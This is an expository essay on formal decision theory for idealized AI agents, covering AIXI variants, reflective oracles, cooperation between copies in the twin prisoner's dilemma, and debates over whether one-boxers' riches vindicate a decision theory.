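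On the second reading, a semimeasure stands for a set of probability distributions, one for each way of distributing the missing probability. Wyeth and Hutter evaluate a policy by the distribution in this set that is worst for it, much as an infra-Bayesian agent does. They do this with the Choquet integral, a form of averaging that works when probabilities don't add up to 1. If rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, the worst outcome for the missing probability is a reward of 0 forever, so both readings give the same value.

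Otherwise they can disagree about what to do. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but ends the history with probability 0.5 before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has weight 2^(−t). Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If the end of the history counts as death, always taking action 2 is worth

Σ_t 2^(−t) · 2^(−t) · 2 = 2/3

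so the agent should take action 1. Wyeth and Hutter note that the Choquet integral gives action 2 a higher value, and it is easy to work out how much higher. The only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation after a loss still pays 1 at every step. Always taking action 2 is then worth 1 + Σ_t 2^(−t) · 2^(−t) = 4/3, and the agent should take action 2.

Adding 0 to the list of possible rewards lowers the value back to 2/3, even if the environment never gives a reward of 0. This detail, which the modeller may have regarded as bookkeeping, determines the agent's choice, as the probability of a filler action does in SPEDT.

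The same question arises for joint AIXI in the copying environment, where the unnormalized mixture repeatedly gives weight to the possibility that no percept comes next. Under the usual value function, the agent would treat this as a risk of death. If the risk seemed greater after action 1 than after action 0, the agent might take action 0 and give up the reward, even though the environment never ends.

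Wyeth and Hutter also let the agent maximize any utility function over histories, including finished ones, as long as the function is continuous, which means roughly that events far in the future make little difference. Without this condition there may be no optimal policy. For example, if the agent gets 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button at step t, it should always wait one more step. Because finished histories also have a utility, the modeller has to decide explicitly how good or bad it is for a history to end. The standard rule assigns a value of 0 to everything after the end, which makes death attractive to an agent whose rewards are all negative.

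Neither reading of the lost probability has a firm justification. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of death, and they concede that ignorance alone is no reason to expect the worst. Normalization avoids the choice by redistributing the lost probability, but they see no canonical way to redistribute it.

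## Agents that predict their own actions and meet similar agents

AIXI and joint AIXI are each harder to compute than any of their hypotheses, so neither can represent its own behaviour or that of an equally powerful agent. Work that began in 2015 solves this problem for agents with unlimited computing power. It also describes learning agents that cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma where causal decision theory and ordinary game theory recommend defection. Whether they cooperate depends largely on their priors, because experience never tests some of the beliefs involved.

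### The grain of truth

Let υ be the process that really generates the agent's history, and ρ the agent's mixture of hypotheses. The agent has a grain of truth if there is a constant c > 0 such that

ρ(h) ≥ c · υ(h) for every history h

This holds whenever υ is one of the hypotheses, with c equal to its prior weight. The mixture's predictions about the entire future then converge to those of υ with probability 1. The expected prediction error, added up over the agent's whole life, is at most log₂(1/c) bits, so if the true hypothesis has prior weight 2^(−20), the total is at most 20 bits. Meulemans and colleagues stress that the world need not be stationary for these results to hold, and that it may contain other agents that are still learning.

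In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer applied this to agents who play the same game repeatedly. If each has a grain of truth about the others, they eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's policy is a best response to the others' policies.

The condition is hard to meet when agents model each other. Suppose two players each show heads or tails in each of many rounds. The matcher wins a round if the sides agree, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. Each thinks the other either always shows heads or always shows tails. In every round after the first, the matcher should therefore show the mismatcher's first move, and the mismatcher should show the opposite of the matcher's first move. Neither policy is in the other player's prior.

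Adding the two policies to the priors does not help. A matcher that expects the mismatcher to oppose its first move can open with heads and show tails from then on, and this policy is again missing from the mismatcher's prior. The class of hypotheses must contain the best responses to mixtures over its own members.

### Reflective oracles

An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers that no program could compute. The best-known oracle tells whether an ordinary program ever halts, but it does not answer questions about programs that consult it. A stronger oracle could answer those questions, but not questions about programs that consult the stronger oracle. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano (2015) found a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that use that same oracle.

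A query consists of a program M, an input h and a number p. It asks whether M, given h, outputs 1 with probability greater than p. M may use random bits and may itself consult the oracle.

For some programs, any fixed answer from the oracle would be wrong. Suppose a program M queries the oracle about whether M's own probability of outputting 1 exceeds 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle always answers yes, M never outputs 1, so the answer is wrong. Always answering no is also wrong, because M then always outputs 1. The definition avoids this contradiction by letting the oracle answer at random when the true probability exactly equals the query's threshold p. If the oracle answers yes half of the time, M outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the random answer is allowed.

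A program may also run forever without output. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never finishes. The oracle then answers all queries about M on this input as if the probability of a 1 were some fixed number q from 0.3 to 0.5. This divides the remaining 0.2 between the two outputs, and the definition doesn't specify the split.

These answers are enough to bring the agent into its own prior. By asking about different values of p, a program can find q for any other program as precisely as it likes. It can therefore approximate a universal mixture over all programs that use the oracle, and this mixture is again a program that uses the oracle. The agent can then estimate the value of each action under the mixture. To choose between actions a and b, whose values lie between 0 and 1, it can write a program that outputs 1 with probability

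½ + ½ · ( V(a) − V(b) )

and ask whether this exceeds ½. The oracle says yes if a is better and no if b is better. If they are equally good, a random answer does no harm. So the agent, too, is a program that uses the oracle, and its prior gives positive weight to worlds in which it and others like it act.

Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein (2016) proved that some reflective oracles are limit computable. This means that an algorithm can keep revising its guesses until they settle on the right answers, although nobody can tell when they have settled. AIXI is limit computable only if it may choose slightly suboptimal actions. Wyeth and Hutter consider the reflective version of AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embedded agency, but say its serious limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computing power. It therefore doesn't meet Demski and Garrabrant's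 requirement that an agent's model fit inside the world it describes.

Meulemans and colleagues introduce a second oracle that answers questions only about the universal mixture's own next prediction. It leaves out the probability of programs that never finish instead of dividing it arbitrarily. However, all agents must share one prior, and each may consult the oracle only a limited number of times per action, so they can only approximate optimal planning.

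### Self-AIXI

Catt and colleagues (2023) proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It keeps two separate mixtures, ξ over environments and ζ over policies. Leaving out discounting, it takes the action with the highest value of

Q(h, a) = Σ_e ξ(e | h a) · ( r(e) + V(h a e) )

where r(e) is the reward in percept e, and V is the total reward to expect if the agent behaves from then on as ζ predicts.

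AIXI optimizes all its later actions, whereas Self-AIXI optimizes only the current one. But ζ learns from the actions the agent takes and comes to predict its improved behaviour, which makes V more accurate. Catt and colleagues showed that Self-AIXI eventually acts like AIXI under certain assumptions. One is that ζ has a grain of truth about the agent's real policy. They did not construct a prior that satisfies this, but reflective oracles make one possible. Another is, roughly, that unusual actions do not lead to situations where the self-model is much further from optimal than usual.

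Without the second assumption, an agent can miss the better option. For example, an agent can either take a reward of 0.6 immediately or open a door and then choose between rewards of 1 and 0. If its self-model gives it only a 50% chance of choosing the 1, it values opening the door at 0.5 and takes the 0.6. It would in fact choose the 1 if it opened the door, but because it never does, it may never learn this. An agent that planned both steps would open the door.

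Meulemans and colleagues disprove Catt and colleagues' conjecture that reasonable classes of hypotheses satisfy the assumption. For any fixed number of planning steps, they construct a universal prior and a computable environment in which the agent never converges to the policy that is best according to its own beliefs, even though it has a grain of truth. They note that Cole Wyeth had pointed out the same failure of Self-AIXI, without a rigorous proof, in the 2025 post *Unbounded Embedded Agency*.

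Self-AIXI also updates its two mixtures separately. It learns about its own policy from its actions and about the environment from its percepts. It therefore never treats its own behaviour as evidence about other agents, even if it knows that they resemble it.

### Beliefs about universes that contain the agent

The embedded Bayesian agents of Meulemans and colleagues have a single prior over universes. A universe λ is a probability distribution over whole histories, so it covers the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The hypotheses of joint AIXI have the same form, but with a reflective oracle the class also includes universes in which such agents live. The mixture

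ρ(h) = Σ_λ w(λ) · λ(h)

supplies both a self-model, ρ(a | h), and a prediction of the next percept, ρ(e | h a). Actions and percepts alike change the weights w(λ).

The optimal version of the agent puts ρ(e | h a) into the usual value function and picks the best action at every step, which makes it an SAEDT agent. Simpler versions plan only k steps ahead and rely on the self-model after that. Self-AIXI does this with k = 1.

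If every universe is deterministic, an agent considering an action excludes all the universes in which it doesn't take that action. The agent then picks the action with the best remaining universes, as if its choice decided which universe it lives in.

As in the hidden-state models, conditioning requires every action to have positive probability after every history. Meulemans and colleagues call this a grain of uncertainty. The prior meets this requirement if it includes one universe where everything happens at random.

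They also consider a causal version, which updates its beliefs on percepts but not on actions. They prefer the evidential version because it has ways to cooperate that the causal one lacks, and because current prediction models in machine learning estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow for interventions. The first reason is persuasive only to someone who already thinks that the cooperation is rational, and the second is a matter of convenience.

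### Similarity between agents

As with joint AIXI, actions are evidence about the environment only if the prior links the two. Suppose a universe λ combines the agent's policy π with an environment ν, which includes any other agents. Let w(π) be the total prior weight of all universes with policy π, and w(ν) the total weight of those with environment ν. The degree of functional similarity in λ is

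S(λ) = log₂ ( w(λ) / ( w(π) · w(ν) ) )

The average of S over the prior is the mutual information between policy and environment, which is the number of bits that knowing one gives about the other.

For example, suppose there are two policies, "cooperate" and "defect", with equal prior weight. The other player is a copy of the agent with probability 0.5 and otherwise an independent draw from the same two policies. The universe in which both cooperate has weight 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375. If policy and environment were independent, its weight would be 0.25, so S = log₂(0.375/0.25), or about 0.58 bits. The universe in which the agent cooperates and the other player defects has weight 0.125, so S = −1 bit. The weighted average of S over all four universes is about 0.19 bits.

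If policy and environment are independent, S is always 0. Its average can be positive even without agents that resemble each other, as it is under a prior that links petting a kitten to infection by a parasite. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that the link could in principle be arbitrary. They focus on agents with a common origin, such as AI systems built from the same base model or organisms that share genes, and on agents that have found similar solutions to similar problems.

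Meulemans and colleagues argue that a universal prior favours universes with similar agents. A program that describes two different agents has to contain the code of both, but if the agents are copies, it can contain the code once and run it twice. If each agent takes 100 bits and we ignore the rest of the universe, the program for the copies needs about 100 bits instead of 200. The universe with copies therefore gets about 2^100 times the weight of a universe with two particular, different agents. They also prove that the mutual information is positive for every choice of universal computer.

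From this they infer that a simplicity prior supports a large initial probability of meeting a copy. The factor of 2^100 is not enough to show this, because it compares individual universes. Given the first agent, the weights of the many possible second agents can add up to nearly 1. A copy has weight 2^(−c), where c is the number of bits it takes to write "run the same code again". So the probability of a copy depends on c, and hence on the universal computer, and need not be close to 1. Even if the mutual information is positive, it may be too small to change any agent's decision.

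### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, let both players get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. They play once and move at the same time. If the other player's move matches the agent's with probability p, whichever move the agent makes, then conditioning on the agent's move gives

- cooperating: 3 · p + 0 · (1 − p) = 3p
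- defecting: 1 · p + 5 · (1 − p) = 5 − 4p

Cooperating is better when 7p > 5, or p > 5/7 (about 0.714). Against an exact copy, p is 1, so cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 1. In the example with two policies, p is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so cooperating yields 2.25 and defecting yields 2.

A causal theorist objects that the agent's choice does not cause the match. If the other player cooperates with some probability c that the agent cannot influence, cooperating is worth 3c and defecting is worth 5c + (1 − c) = 1 + 4c, so defecting is better by 1 + c whatever the value of c. Meulemans and colleagues accept the causal premise in their model of repeated games. In each universe, the players choose independently given the history, and their moves are linked only because the agent doesn't know which universe it is in.

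They reply that similar agents behave alike because their policies have common causes, and that an agent should take this into account. On average, under the agent's own prior, a mixture that includes the link between policy and environment predicts at least as well as one that treats them as independent. This is a good reason to believe in the link. But a two-boxer in Newcomb's problem also believes that the choice and the prediction are correlated, and still denies that this should affect the choice. The rest of the reply is that copies who cooperate earn more than copies who defect, which repeats the argument for one-boxing.

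An agent's cooperation does not reveal which decision theory it follows. An agent that treats its actions as interventions can cooperate if its prior includes an environment that copies its moves, because it then thinks its cooperation causes the other player to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues show that such an agent can cooperate under the same condition on the prior as the evidential agent. They consider the copying environment ad hoc, because the other player is really a separate agent. However, it is a natural hypothesis if hypotheses are weighted by program length, since its program only has to return the agent's own action.

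### Finding out that the other player is a copy

Meulemans and colleagues examine a repeated version of the game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The two agents are copies of each other but do not know it, and each cares only about the current round. Each agent assigns prior probability α to the other being a copy, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy is drawn independently from the same prior over deterministic policies.

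Cooperating gives the agent a payoff 1 higher than defecting if the other player is a copy, and 1 lower if the other player is independent, whatever that independent player does. The agent therefore cooperates when it thinks the other player is more likely than not to be a copy.

Let m_k be the prior probability that a policy defects in all of the first k rounds if the other player does so too. After k rounds of mutual defection, the copy hypothesis has had to account for one such policy and the alternative for two. So

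P(copy) = α / ( α + (1 − α) · m_k )

For example, suppose m_k = 0.1 + 0.9/2^k, so a tenth of the prior weight is on policies that never stop defecting.

| Rounds of mutual defection | m_k | P(copy) if α = 0.2 | P(copy) if α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.2125 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Limit | 0.1 | – | 0.34 |

With α = 0.2, the agents defect for three rounds and cooperate from then on. With α = 0.05, they defect forever. Each agent is in fact playing against a copy, but the probability it assigns to this never rises above 0.345, because two unrelated players who always defect would produce the same history. The threshold between these outcomes is α = 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09.

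### Embedded equilibria and the convergence theorem

Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium of this game, since either player would gain by defecting if the other's policy stayed the same. Meulemans and colleagues therefore define two new kinds of equilibrium.

In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent has a policy and a mixture that meet two conditions. First, the policy is best under the agent's own mixture when the agent evaluates actions by conditioning on them. Second, the mixture gives the true probabilities for the histories that actually occur. In the approximate version, these probabilities may be off by up to ε.

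If an agent is certain to cooperate, it cannot condition on defecting. The definition therefore uses a sequence of mixtures that give every action positive probability and approach the agent's final beliefs. For example, let both players cooperate with probability 1 − δ and both defect with probability δ. However small δ is, the other player is certain to defect given that the agent does. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting is then worth 1 and cooperating is worth 3, so mutual cooperation is a subjective embedded equilibrium.

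An embedded equilibrium replaces the agents' private beliefs with common knowledge of one another's policies and of a distribution q over possible universes. The true probabilities apply to actions the agents actually take, and q gives the probabilities for all other actions. If q keeps the other players' policies fixed, this gives the Nash equilibria. If q contains only universes in which both players make the same move, mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium. But q comes from outside the theory, from nature or a designer, and it already specifies what the other player would do if the agent defected.

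Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective one, but the reverse does not hold. In contrast, Kalai and Lehrer showed that in repeated games, each subjective version of a Nash equilibrium leads to the same play as some ordinary Nash equilibrium.

Meulemans and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for infinitely repeated games in which all agents see every past move and know their own payoffs. Suppose each agent's mixture has a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty, and each agent always takes the action that is best by conditioning. Then for every ε > 0 there is a finite time after which, with probability above 1 − ε, the agents' policies and mixtures form an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium of the rest of the game. If all agents have the same mixture, their play also approaches that of an approximate embedded equilibrium.

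A similar result holds for environments in which the agents observe different things. Their private histories act like correlated signals, which the equilibrium takes into account. Universal agents that use a reflective oracle satisfy the conditions if the rest of their environment is also a program with access to that oracle.

### Beliefs about actions that no agent takes

The theorem guarantees accurate predictions only for what the agents actually do. An equilibrium also depends on what they believe about the alternatives. In the one-shot dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that always sees the same outcome may hold either of two beliefs about the action it never takes:

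| What both players do | What the agent believes the other would do if it deviated | Value of keeping to its action | Value of deviating | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Defect as well | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| Cooperate | Still cooperate | 3 | 5 | No |
| Defect | Still defect | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Defect | Cooperate as well | 1 | 3 | No |

No observation distinguishes the first row from the second, or the third from the fourth. Only the prior does.

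Meulemans and colleagues prove that when agents must also learn what their rewards are, any deterministic policies in any environment form a subjective embedded equilibrium for some choice of mixtures. For example, an agent that earns 0.1 per step and never presses a button that pays 1 satisfies the definition if it believes the button pays nothing. The definition alone therefore rules out no deterministic behaviour. Similarly, a dogmatic prior can make almost any policy optimal for AIXI.

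Meulemans and colleagues conclude that agents need to explore more, and suggest adapting methods such as Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a hypothesis at random from its beliefs and acts on it for a while. This would help the agent with the button. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, however, exploration can destroy the cooperation.

Suppose two copies normally cooperate, but each explores by defecting in a random 1% of rounds, independently of the other. When one defects, the other still cooperates 99% of the time. Defecting therefore earns 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.96 on average, while cooperating earns 0.99 × 3 = 2.97. An agent that learns from these rounds will conclude that defecting is better.

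This follows from the convergence of beliefs. In the repeated game, the players' moves are independent given the history. If an agent keeps taking every action with at least some fixed probability, a grain of truth makes its beliefs about every action accurate, so it learns that the other player's current move doesn't depend on its own. Conditioning on an action then gives the same result as intervening on it, and the evidential agent defects like the causal one. The agent can keep believing that the other player would match a defection only if its own probability of defecting shrinks towards zero, or if the two copies share a source of randomness and so defect in the same rounds. The model of repeated games excludes such shared randomness.

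## How to read a comparison of decision theories

A formal model shows what each theory recommends, but readers usually also want to know which recommendation is better. Everitt and colleagues judge a theory by whether its followers win, meaning that they get the most utility, even if this requires crazy decisions. Causal and evidential decision theory each do badly by this standard in some of the paper's five problems, so Everitt and colleagues conclude that neither is the final answer. They may be right, but this doesn't follow from their model, which lacks the information needed to determine which theory's followers get the most utility.

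### The table and its winners

| Problem | SAEDT | SPEDT | SCDT | Counted as winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | One-box | One-box | Two-box | One-box |
| Newcomb with a contract | Refuse, one-box | Refuse, one-box | Sign, one-box | Refuse, one-box |
| Newcomb with looking | Don't look, one-box | Don't look, one-box | Indifferent to looking, two-box | Indifferent to looking, one-box |
| Toxoplasmosis | Don't pet | Don't pet | Pet | Pet |
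| Sequential toxoplasmosis | Doctor, don't pet | No doctor, don't pet | Doctor, pet | Doctor, pet |

Everitt and colleagues say that SCDT does badly in the Newcomb problems and that the evidential theories do badly in the toxoplasmosis problems. The second claim is too harsh on SAEDT in the sequential toxoplasmosis problem. There, SAEDT and SCDT agents both see the doctor, lose 4 and never meet a kitten, and they differ only in what they would have done if they had met one.

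The two main verdicts also rest on different comparisons. One-boxing wins, they write, because you end up richer, which compares agents who one-box with agents who two-box. The same comparison favors leaving the kitten alone, since agents who do so average −2 in the model and agents who pet it average −7. Petting wins because it yields more utility, which is true of a single agent whose infection is already settled. That comparison favors two-boxing, which yields $1,000 more for a single agent once the contents of the box are settled.

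### One model under two names

The problem is easier to see with smaller sums of money. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing, the transparent box holds 1, and the predictor is right 80% of the time. We also add 10 to every utility in the toxoplasmosis problem, which doesn't change anyone's choice. The "bonus" is the transparent box in the first problem and the pleasure of petting in the second.

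| Hidden state | Prior | Probability of giving up the bonus | Utility without the bonus | Utility with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full box | 0.5 | 0.8 | 10 | 11 |
| Healthy | 0.5 | 0.8 | 10 | 11 |
| Empty box | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Infected | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |

The rows match in pairs, so the values match too. The evidential value of giving up the bonus is 0.8 × 10 = 8, and that of taking it is 0.2 × 11 + 0.8 × 1 = 3. The causal values are 5 for giving it up and 6 for taking it. Each value is 10 more than the corresponding published value for the toxoplasmosis problem (−2 and −7 evidential, −5 and −4 causal).

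A rule that takes only these probabilities and utilities as input must therefore treat the two problems alike. It can one-box and leave the kitten alone, or two-box and pet the kitten, but it cannot one-box and pet the kitten. No such rule can win both problems, so this failure is not specific to causal or evidential theory.

Anyone who one-boxes in the original Newcomb problem because one-boxers end up richer has the same reason to one-box here, where one-boxers average 8 and two-boxers average 3. The original has a better predictor and a larger prize, but Everitt and colleagues themselves argue that a predictor need not be much better than chance if the stakes are high enough.

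The problems differ in whether the hidden state would change if the agent's policy changed. Suppose a designer builds 1,000 agents that give up the bonus and 1,000 that take it. A predictor who examines them and is right 80% of the time fills the box for 800 of the one-boxers and 200 of the two-boxers, so the one-boxers average 8 and the two-boxers 3. A parasite that infects agents regardless of their design makes 500 in each group ill, so the petters average 6 and the others 5. Under these assumptions, one-boxing and petting win. The numbers are calculated from the published model using the smaller sums of money, but the assumptions about the predictor and the parasite are not part of that model and have to be added.

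To average a policy's results over the hidden states, we weight each state by a probability. We call these probabilities the scoring distribution. The next table uses two scoring distributions to evaluate the policies that the three theories recommend, with the original payoffs. In each cell, the left figure is the average when the hidden state keeps its prior probabilities, and the right figure is the average when those probabilities depend on the policy.

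| Problem | SAEDT | SPEDT | SCDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | 500,000 / 990,000 | 500,000 / 990,000 | 501,000 / 11,000 |
| Newcomb with a contract | 500,000 / 990,000 | 500,000 / 990,000 | 700,000 / 700,000 |
| Newcomb with looking | 500,000 / 990,000 | 500,000 / 990,000 | 501,000 / 11,000 |
| Toxoplasmosis | −5 / −2 | −5 / −2 | −4 / −7 |
| Sequential toxoplasmosis | −4 / −4 | −5 / −2 | −4 / −4 |

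(The −2 for SPEDT in the sequential problem assumes that infected agents who fall sick early have the same attitude to kittens as other infected agents.)

SCDT comes first or ties for first in all five problems when the hidden state is fixed, and SPEDT does when the hidden state depends on the policy. The results are mixed only if we score the Newcomb problems by one distribution and the toxoplasmosis problems by the other. There are good reasons to do this, but they concern how predictors and parasites work rather than the decision theories themselves.

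### Putting the difference into the model

A policy-dependent environment can include this information directly, because the modeller specifies the probability of a full box or an infection for each policy. The mechanised causal graphs of MacDermott and colleagues represent it by the direction of an arrow. In these graphs, D is the agent's decision and R is its decision rule, a separate variable with an arrow to D.

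In Newcomb's problem, another arrow runs from R to the mechanism that produces the prediction, because the predictor responds to what kind of agent this is. In the toxoplasmosis problem, the arrow should run from the parasite to R, because the parasite influences what kind of agent this is. MacDermott and colleagues mention the older smoking version of this problem but draw no graph for it, so the toxoplasmosis graph described here is an application of their method.

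An agent can condition or intervene on either variable. With the small payoffs, the values of giving up and taking the bonus are:

| Operation | Newcomb | Toxoplasmosis, plus 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on D | 8 and 3 | 8 and 3 |
| Intervene on D | 5 and 6 | 5 and 6 |
| Condition on R | 8 and 3 | 8 and 3 |
| Intervene on R | 8 and 3 | 5 and 6 |

Only intervening on R gives different answers in the two problems. In Newcomb's problem, the intervention affects the prediction through the arrow from R. In the toxoplasmosis problem, it removes the arrow from the parasite to R, so the probability of infection stays at 0.5. An agent that chooses its rule this way therefore one-boxes and pets the cat.

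MacDermott and colleagues use the graphs to sort six theories along two dimensions. The first is whether a theory conditions, intervenes in a graph of physical causes, or intervenes in a graph that also has arrows for logical dependence. The second is whether it updates, which means choosing D given the agent's observations, or is updateless, which means choosing R without conditioning on them.

| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent box | Prisoner's dilemma with a twin |
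|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential, updating | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| Causal, updating | Two-box | Two-box | Defect |
| Functional, updating | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| Evidential, updateless | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |
| Causal, updateless | One-box | One-box | Defect |
| Functional, updateless | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |

The twin runs the same source code as the agent. If an intervention on R changes only what this agent's copy of the code compiles to, the twin is unaffected and the agent does better by defecting. If it changes what every copy compiles to, the twin changes too. Yudkowsky and Soares use the second kind of intervention in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017).

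The choice of test problems affects which theories look alike. Updateless evidential theory and functional theory agree in all three columns, but they would differ in a kitten column, since functional theory recommends petting the kitten and updateless evidential theory doesn't. MacDermott and colleagues give this difference little weight because philosophers question whether the smoking problem is well defined. They prefer to treat updateless evidential theory as an adequate substitute for functional theory, partly because it needs only observational data, whereas nobody can yet say how an agent would learn what follows from a logical intervention.

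An experimenter can at least test a physical intervention on the rule, by assigning rules to agents at random and recording the results. The results depend on when she assigns the rules. If she does so before the predictor examines the agents, one-boxers average 8 and two-boxers average 3. If she does so afterwards, one-boxers average 5 and two-boxers average 6. The graph gives the result of each intervention but doesn't specify which one corresponds to an agent's choice, so a two-boxer can accept the whole graph and still argue that choosing in front of the boxes corresponds to the later assignment.

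### Does winning show that a theory is right?

Philosophers call the appeal to the one-boxers' riches the "why ain'cha rich" argument. Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) similarly faults causal decision theory for recommending low-scoring actions in a broad class of problems where high scores are possible.

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis gives the two-boxers' reply that there was no million for them to take, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He takes from Gibbard and Harper the moral that someone who predicts behaviour well and rewards predicted irrationality will make irrational people rich.

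Lewis shows that one-boxers don't have to accept this moral, so two-boxers can't rely on it as something that holds whatever rationality turns out to be. Suppose a reliable predictor announces that she will fill the opaque box if and only if she predicts the choice that evidential theory rejects. If the theory rejects two-boxing, two-boxers will find the million, which makes two-boxing the better news, so the theory recommends it. Likewise, if it rejects one-boxing, it ends up recommending one-boxing. If the two choices tie, she never fills the box, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 and they don't tie. Every case ends in contradiction, so no such predictor is possible. Evidential agents can find that someone has rewarded what they consider irrational, but they can't have expected it. Lewis regrets that this leaves a standoff, in which either side can consistently keep its view of what the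 riches show.

Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, makes the disagreement more exact with a dialogue between Erica, who one-boxes, and Chloe, who two-boxes. Erica thinks about long runs: a rational chooser is one whom nobody facing the same choice many times would be expected to beat. Chloe objects that Erica's long run has more money in it. With the small payoffs and the 80% predictor, the averages are:

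| Whose long run | One-boxing there | Two-boxing there |
|---|---|---|
| The one-boxer's, with 80% full boxes | 8 | 9 |
| The two-boxer's, with 20% full boxes | 2 | 3 |

Erica compares her 8 with Chloe's 3. Chloe wants to compare what each of them would earn from the same boxes. Those figures are in the same row, and in every row two-boxing earns 1 more.

Chloe's proposal has a problem in a game with two doors. A predictor who is right 80% of the time has put $100 behind the door she expects the player not to choose. A player who always picks the black door averages $20, but always picking white in those same games would have averaged $80, so black is irrational. By symmetry, so is white. Chloe then tries evaluating strategies that randomize between the doors. An even mix seems to earn $50, but Erica points out that if the predictor can foresee both the mix and the door it selects, it earns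 only $20. Chloe finally adopts a new causal theory that links rationality to creating wealth over the long run, not to having it.

Evidential theorists also have to restrict which winners count. In Gallow's dialogue, a third player, Fred, sees a million in one transparent box and leaves the $1,000 in the other. He ends up richer than Erica did in that game, but Erica agrees that he chose badly and replies that he faced a different choice because he had different evidence. MacDermott and colleagues note that in the transparent-box problem the argument counts against both evidential and causal agents, because each takes both boxes and ends up far poorer on average than an agent bound to take one full box. The argument also counts against an evidential agent that pays to avoid looking into the opaque box.

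Some causal theorists have looked for a case in which evidential agents predictably end up poorer than causal agents. Frank Arntzenius proposed one, and *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'* (2012) objects, among other things, that his example is subtly incoherent. Ian Wells proposed another in 2019, in which the two kinds of agent are supposed to have the same opportunities. According to *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Wells's description fits four different decision problems, and evidential agents do at least as well as causal agents in all four.

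Others have attacked the reply that two-boxers lacked the opportunity to get rich. *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* compares two-boxers with agents in Frankfurt cases, which are well-known thought experiments about free will in which somebody would step in if the agent were about to decide differently, but never has to. It argues that anyone who accepts the usual description of those agents' lost opportunities cannot use the reply. *Richness and rationality* sides with Lewis and holds that the argument from riches doesn't settle the debate. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* makes a related complaint. It says the claims that functional decision theory is better at getting utility are too vague to help, and implausible once made precise.

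I do not think these replies are all equally strong, but none of them removes the need for a choice of long run, and

 that choice already favours one side.

### Fair problems

Perhaps a theory need only win in fair problems, since losing doesn't count against a theory when somebody fines its followers for following it. Skalse (2021) argues in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* that no theory wins even with this restriction, unless "fair" excludes more than it seems to.

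Let T be any decision theory. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds $2,000 if T forbids taking it and nothing if T permits it. The agent knows this and may take one box.

| What T permits | Opaque box holds | A follower of T gets | A rival can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | Nothing | Nothing | $1,000 |
| Either box | Nothing | Nothing or $1,000 | $1,000 |

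Whatever T permits, some rival theory does at least as well and may do better. Adding a special clause to T for this problem doesn't help, because a similar problem can be constructed for the amended theory. If T's advice depends on the agent's prior, the person who fills the box can take the prior into account.

The problem is hard to dismiss as unfair. The money depends on what T recommends in this problem, not on which theory the agent follows, so every agent finds the same boxes. Two-boxers therefore cannot reply that other agents had better options. Nobody has to predict the agent either, only to work out what T recommends, which T's followers must be able to do anyway.

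Skalse considers two other ways to avoid this problem. One is to say that followers of T are right to take the transparent box, since they would get nothing if T recommended the opaque one. But an agent who follows a rival theory, takes the opaque box and leaves with $2,000 hardly seems wrong, so the rational choice would depend on which theory an agent already follows.

The other is to deny that T's followers and their rivals face the same problem. Skalse distinguishes three senses in which two problems can be the same. They are physically equivalent if they have the same states, actions, consequences and utilities, experientially equivalent if the agents observe the same things, and epistemically equivalent if the agents give every proposition the same probability. For example, if an evidential agent knows its own theory, its taking the opaque box would be evidence that evidential theory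 permits this and that the box is empty, so the agent values that box at nothing and takes the $1,000. A rival's choice would not be evidence of this, so the two agents see the same boxes but have different beliefs about them.

Requiring epistemic equivalence removes the counterexample, but it also rules out many comparisons in Newcomb's problem. If an evidential agent and a causal agent each know their own theory, each can predict its own choice and infer what is in the box, so their beliefs differ too. The five published comparisons meet the requirement because all three theories use the same model μ, in which the agent is unsure what it will do. Leike and Everitt explain in their notebook that consistency requires this uncertainty, since an agent that knew its action could decide to take another. So the agents face the same problem only because none of them knows which theory it follows.

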